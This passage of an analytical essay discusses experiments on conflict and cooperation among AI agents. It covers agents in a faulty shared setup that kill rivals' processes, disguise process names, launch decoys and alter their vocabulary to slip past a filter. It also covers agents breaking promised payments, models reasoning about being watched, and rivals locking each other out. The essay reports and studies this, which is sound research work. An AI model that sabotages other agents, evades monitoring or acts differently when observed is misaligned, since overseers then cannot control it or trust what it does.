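*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends rules that agents cannot renegotiate. Agents should have only the administrator rights they need, they should have to stop and ask when instructions conflict, and someone else should judge whether they have finished the job. A coordinator could also have prevented the conflict by choosing one language at the start.

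Such a coordinator needs real power. In another test, Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, which the commentary attributes to that agent being unable to cancel work or control budgets.

### A conflict that nobody planned

The commentary also points out that the researchers set up both the incompatible instructions and the administrator rights, which rarely occur together in ordinary use. The experiment therefore shows how such a conflict can develop, but not how often conflicts would start.

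Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an accident that partly answers this objection. Agents were solving mathematics problems, and a faulty setup sometimes started several of them in the same working directory, where they had to share files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could make. Many agents ended the other agents' processes and tried to protect their own. Some disguised the names of their own processes, launched decoys, or left programs running in the background to stop duplicates.

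These tasks were compatible, since one agent's solution did not prevent another's, but the agents came into conflict because they shared resources. If five agents share a limit of 100 requests an hour, each gets 20 on average, but an agent that stops the other four can use all 100. Telescope and ship builders compete for steel in the same way.

Some of the agents wrongly thought that an automatic filter was stopping them because of certain words in their reasoning, so they began to disguise their vocabulary. Others may have mistaken a duplicate process for something left over from their own work. Anthropic observed this behaviour in only one faulty setup, which is too little to estimate how often it happens. But it shows that agents can begin attacking one another without anyone giving them incompatible goals.

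Newer models seem to avoid such collisions when they have room. In the game-building test, a group of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code, and a group of 80 running Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few of these made it into the game. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, most changes did, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high success rate with a good deal of work on shared files. The tendency to keep to separate files fits the suggestion that rivals avoid conflict while there is unclaimed material, which the agents competing over the back end did not have.

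### Cooperation under different rules

The agents in these conflicts had to invent their own ways of making peace. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead supplied four arrangements for cooperating and compared how well they worked. Six language models, each told to maximise its own points, played four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between A and B, the four arrangements would work as follows.

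- **Repetition.** The same players meet again and remember earlier rounds. A gains 20 units by raiding once, but loses 30 in every later round if B never forgives it. Holding back is better if the chance of another round is above 40 per cent. In the experiment, this chance was 80 per cent.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see how a new partner has behaved towards others.
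- **Mediation.** Players may hand their decision to a mediator whose rule is public. Suppose it holds back for both sides if both delegate, and raids on behalf of a side that delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 50 units by delegating and 20 by raiding. Whatever B does, delegating is never worse for A than raiding.
- **Contracts.** Players may agree on payments that depend on what each does. Suppose that a side that raids alone must pay its victim 25 units. If B holds back, A gets 50 by holding back and 45 by raiding. If B raids, A gets 35 by holding back and 20 by raiding.

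The agents themselves proposed mediators and contracts, then voted on them. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four arrangements, provided that further rounds are likely enough in the first two. Universal defection is also an equilibrium. In practice, results differed greatly between the arrangements. In the table, 0 per cent means players scored no more than if everyone had defected, and 100 per cent means they scored as much as if everyone had cooperated.

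| Arrangement | Equal mix of six models | After more successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | 23% or 32%, depending on the version | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that scored well became more common. Without an arrangement to support cooperation, this competition made outcomes worse because the more cooperative models disappeared. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the competition made cooperation nearly universal.

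Earlier studies had found that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less, but Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models almost always defected in one-off games, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Since the researchers had told the models to maximise their own points, defection was the correct answer in the one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. When the models cooperated under the other rules, they mostly gave self-interest as their reason. This supports the earlier point that changing the game can increase cooperation even when greater intelligence does not.

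Reputation worked worst. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, and showing them more of a partner's history reduced cooperation further. This somewhat supports Kokotajlo's suspicion that reputation might restrain AIs less than it restrains people. But the cause may only be that these models handle long records badly, a problem a superintelligence would not have.

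The researchers' software enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's rule. A and B would first have to build a system they both trusted to do this. Repeated play needs no enforcer, but it protects a player only if its rival cannot remove it from the game. An agent that locks out its rivals, as some did in the contest over the back end, need not fear retaliation in the next round.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

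*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the form of a contract matters. Two agents crossed a small board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the right colour for each move. One began with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue, so they often needed each other's help. Each agent scored 20 points plus 5 for every chip it had left if it reached the goal, and nothing otherwise.

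Without a contract, the agents could promise to pay for each other's later moves. Six models, each playing a copy of itself, failed to keep 32 per cent of these promises on average, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B.

In one version, the agents negotiated a contract that software carried out automatically, and any agent that could not hand over what it owed scored zero. This raised the joint score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. In another version, the contract was the agents' conversation, which a separate model interpreted whenever one of them moved. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with an automatic one, and only 46 per cent with one in ordinary language.

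The ordinary-language and automatic contracts both promised help with about 1.3 squares per agent, but each agent needed help with two, so the agents still had to trade afterwards. Agents with an ordinary-language contract were more likely to treat it as sufficient and refuse further trades. An incomplete agreement can therefore be worse than none if the parties stop negotiating once they have it.

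On some boards, one agent could reach the goal alone and the other could not. Automatic contracts raised the weaker agent's score by 68 per cent on average but brought the stronger one no significant gain. About half of these contracts covered an equal number of squares for each side, which left the stronger agent with the same 70 points it could score alone. It could have asked for help on two squares in return for each one it helped with, but Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to find the new routes that would have made such a deal useful.

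The even exchanges probably don't reflect a firm preference for fairness. When the agents bargained directly over points on these boards, in 39 per cent of cases only one side received anything from the other. Stronger agents that made take-it-or-leave-it offers gained 7.4 points on average. How equally the agents divided the gains depended on what the contract let them bargain over.

### Copies that all defect at once

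Anthropic also had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time. This left no cooperating partner to exploit and badly reduced their scores.

This result is a problem for the argument that similar agents will cooperate because each expects the other to choose as it does. These agents did choose alike, but badly. Similarity favours cooperation only if agents notice it and take it into account when deciding. The agents might also have defected because the game was about to end, since nobody can punish a defection in the last round. Anthropic describes the result in one sentence and gives no scores, so it is weak evidence for any particular explanation.

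### What carries over to superintelligent rivals

The three agents fighting over the back end were copies of one model, so they probably had much the same underlying values despite their different instructions. Once they understood the situation, they could treat their dispute as a misunderstanding between colleagues and ask a human to decide. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the dispute is closer to miscoordination than to conflict. A and B, by contrast, would still disagree after explaining themselves perfectly, and they might not accept any higher authority.

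An agent can also abandon a goal that comes only from its instructions. The agents for Go and TypeScript did so when they lost the tournament. An optimiser that judged every outcome by the number of telescopes would concede only if it expected conceding to produce more telescopes. Goals that depend on instructions or circumstances can still do harm. Anderson points out that when one copy adopts a bad goal in a particular situation, other copies are likely to do the same.

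The models presumably learned from human writing and later training to apologise, write notes to colleagues and appeal to fairness. They may also have suspected that someone was judging them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often reasons about being graded or tested, sometimes without putting this into words. Some of the truces may therefore depend on the models expecting that people are watching and would disapprove of a lockout.

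The stakes were small because an agent that lost the back end failed at one task, whereas a superintelligence that lost its domain might never get it back. Higher stakes could make a rival less willing to concede, but also more willing to give something up for a reliable agreement. The agents in the faulty setup faced something closer to elimination, and they responded with decoys and attacks. There is no lower-stakes version of that case to compare it with, so the danger to the agents may not explain their behaviour.

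The progression from the older models' failures to Mythos 5's truces does not show that superintelligences would make peace almost every time, because newer models differ in training as well as ability, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. All of the models also came from one company. *CoopEval* mixed models from several developers and found that contracts still worked well, but its agents had no way to sabotage one another.

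The agents' incentives are more likely than their behaviour to carry over to superintelligences. An agent gains by locking out its rival first, and an agent that proposes how to settle a dispute can choose a test it expects to win. Neither incentive depends on human habits or on the agents being copies of each other. Superintelligences would face both, though they might foresee them and agree on terms before any of them attacked.
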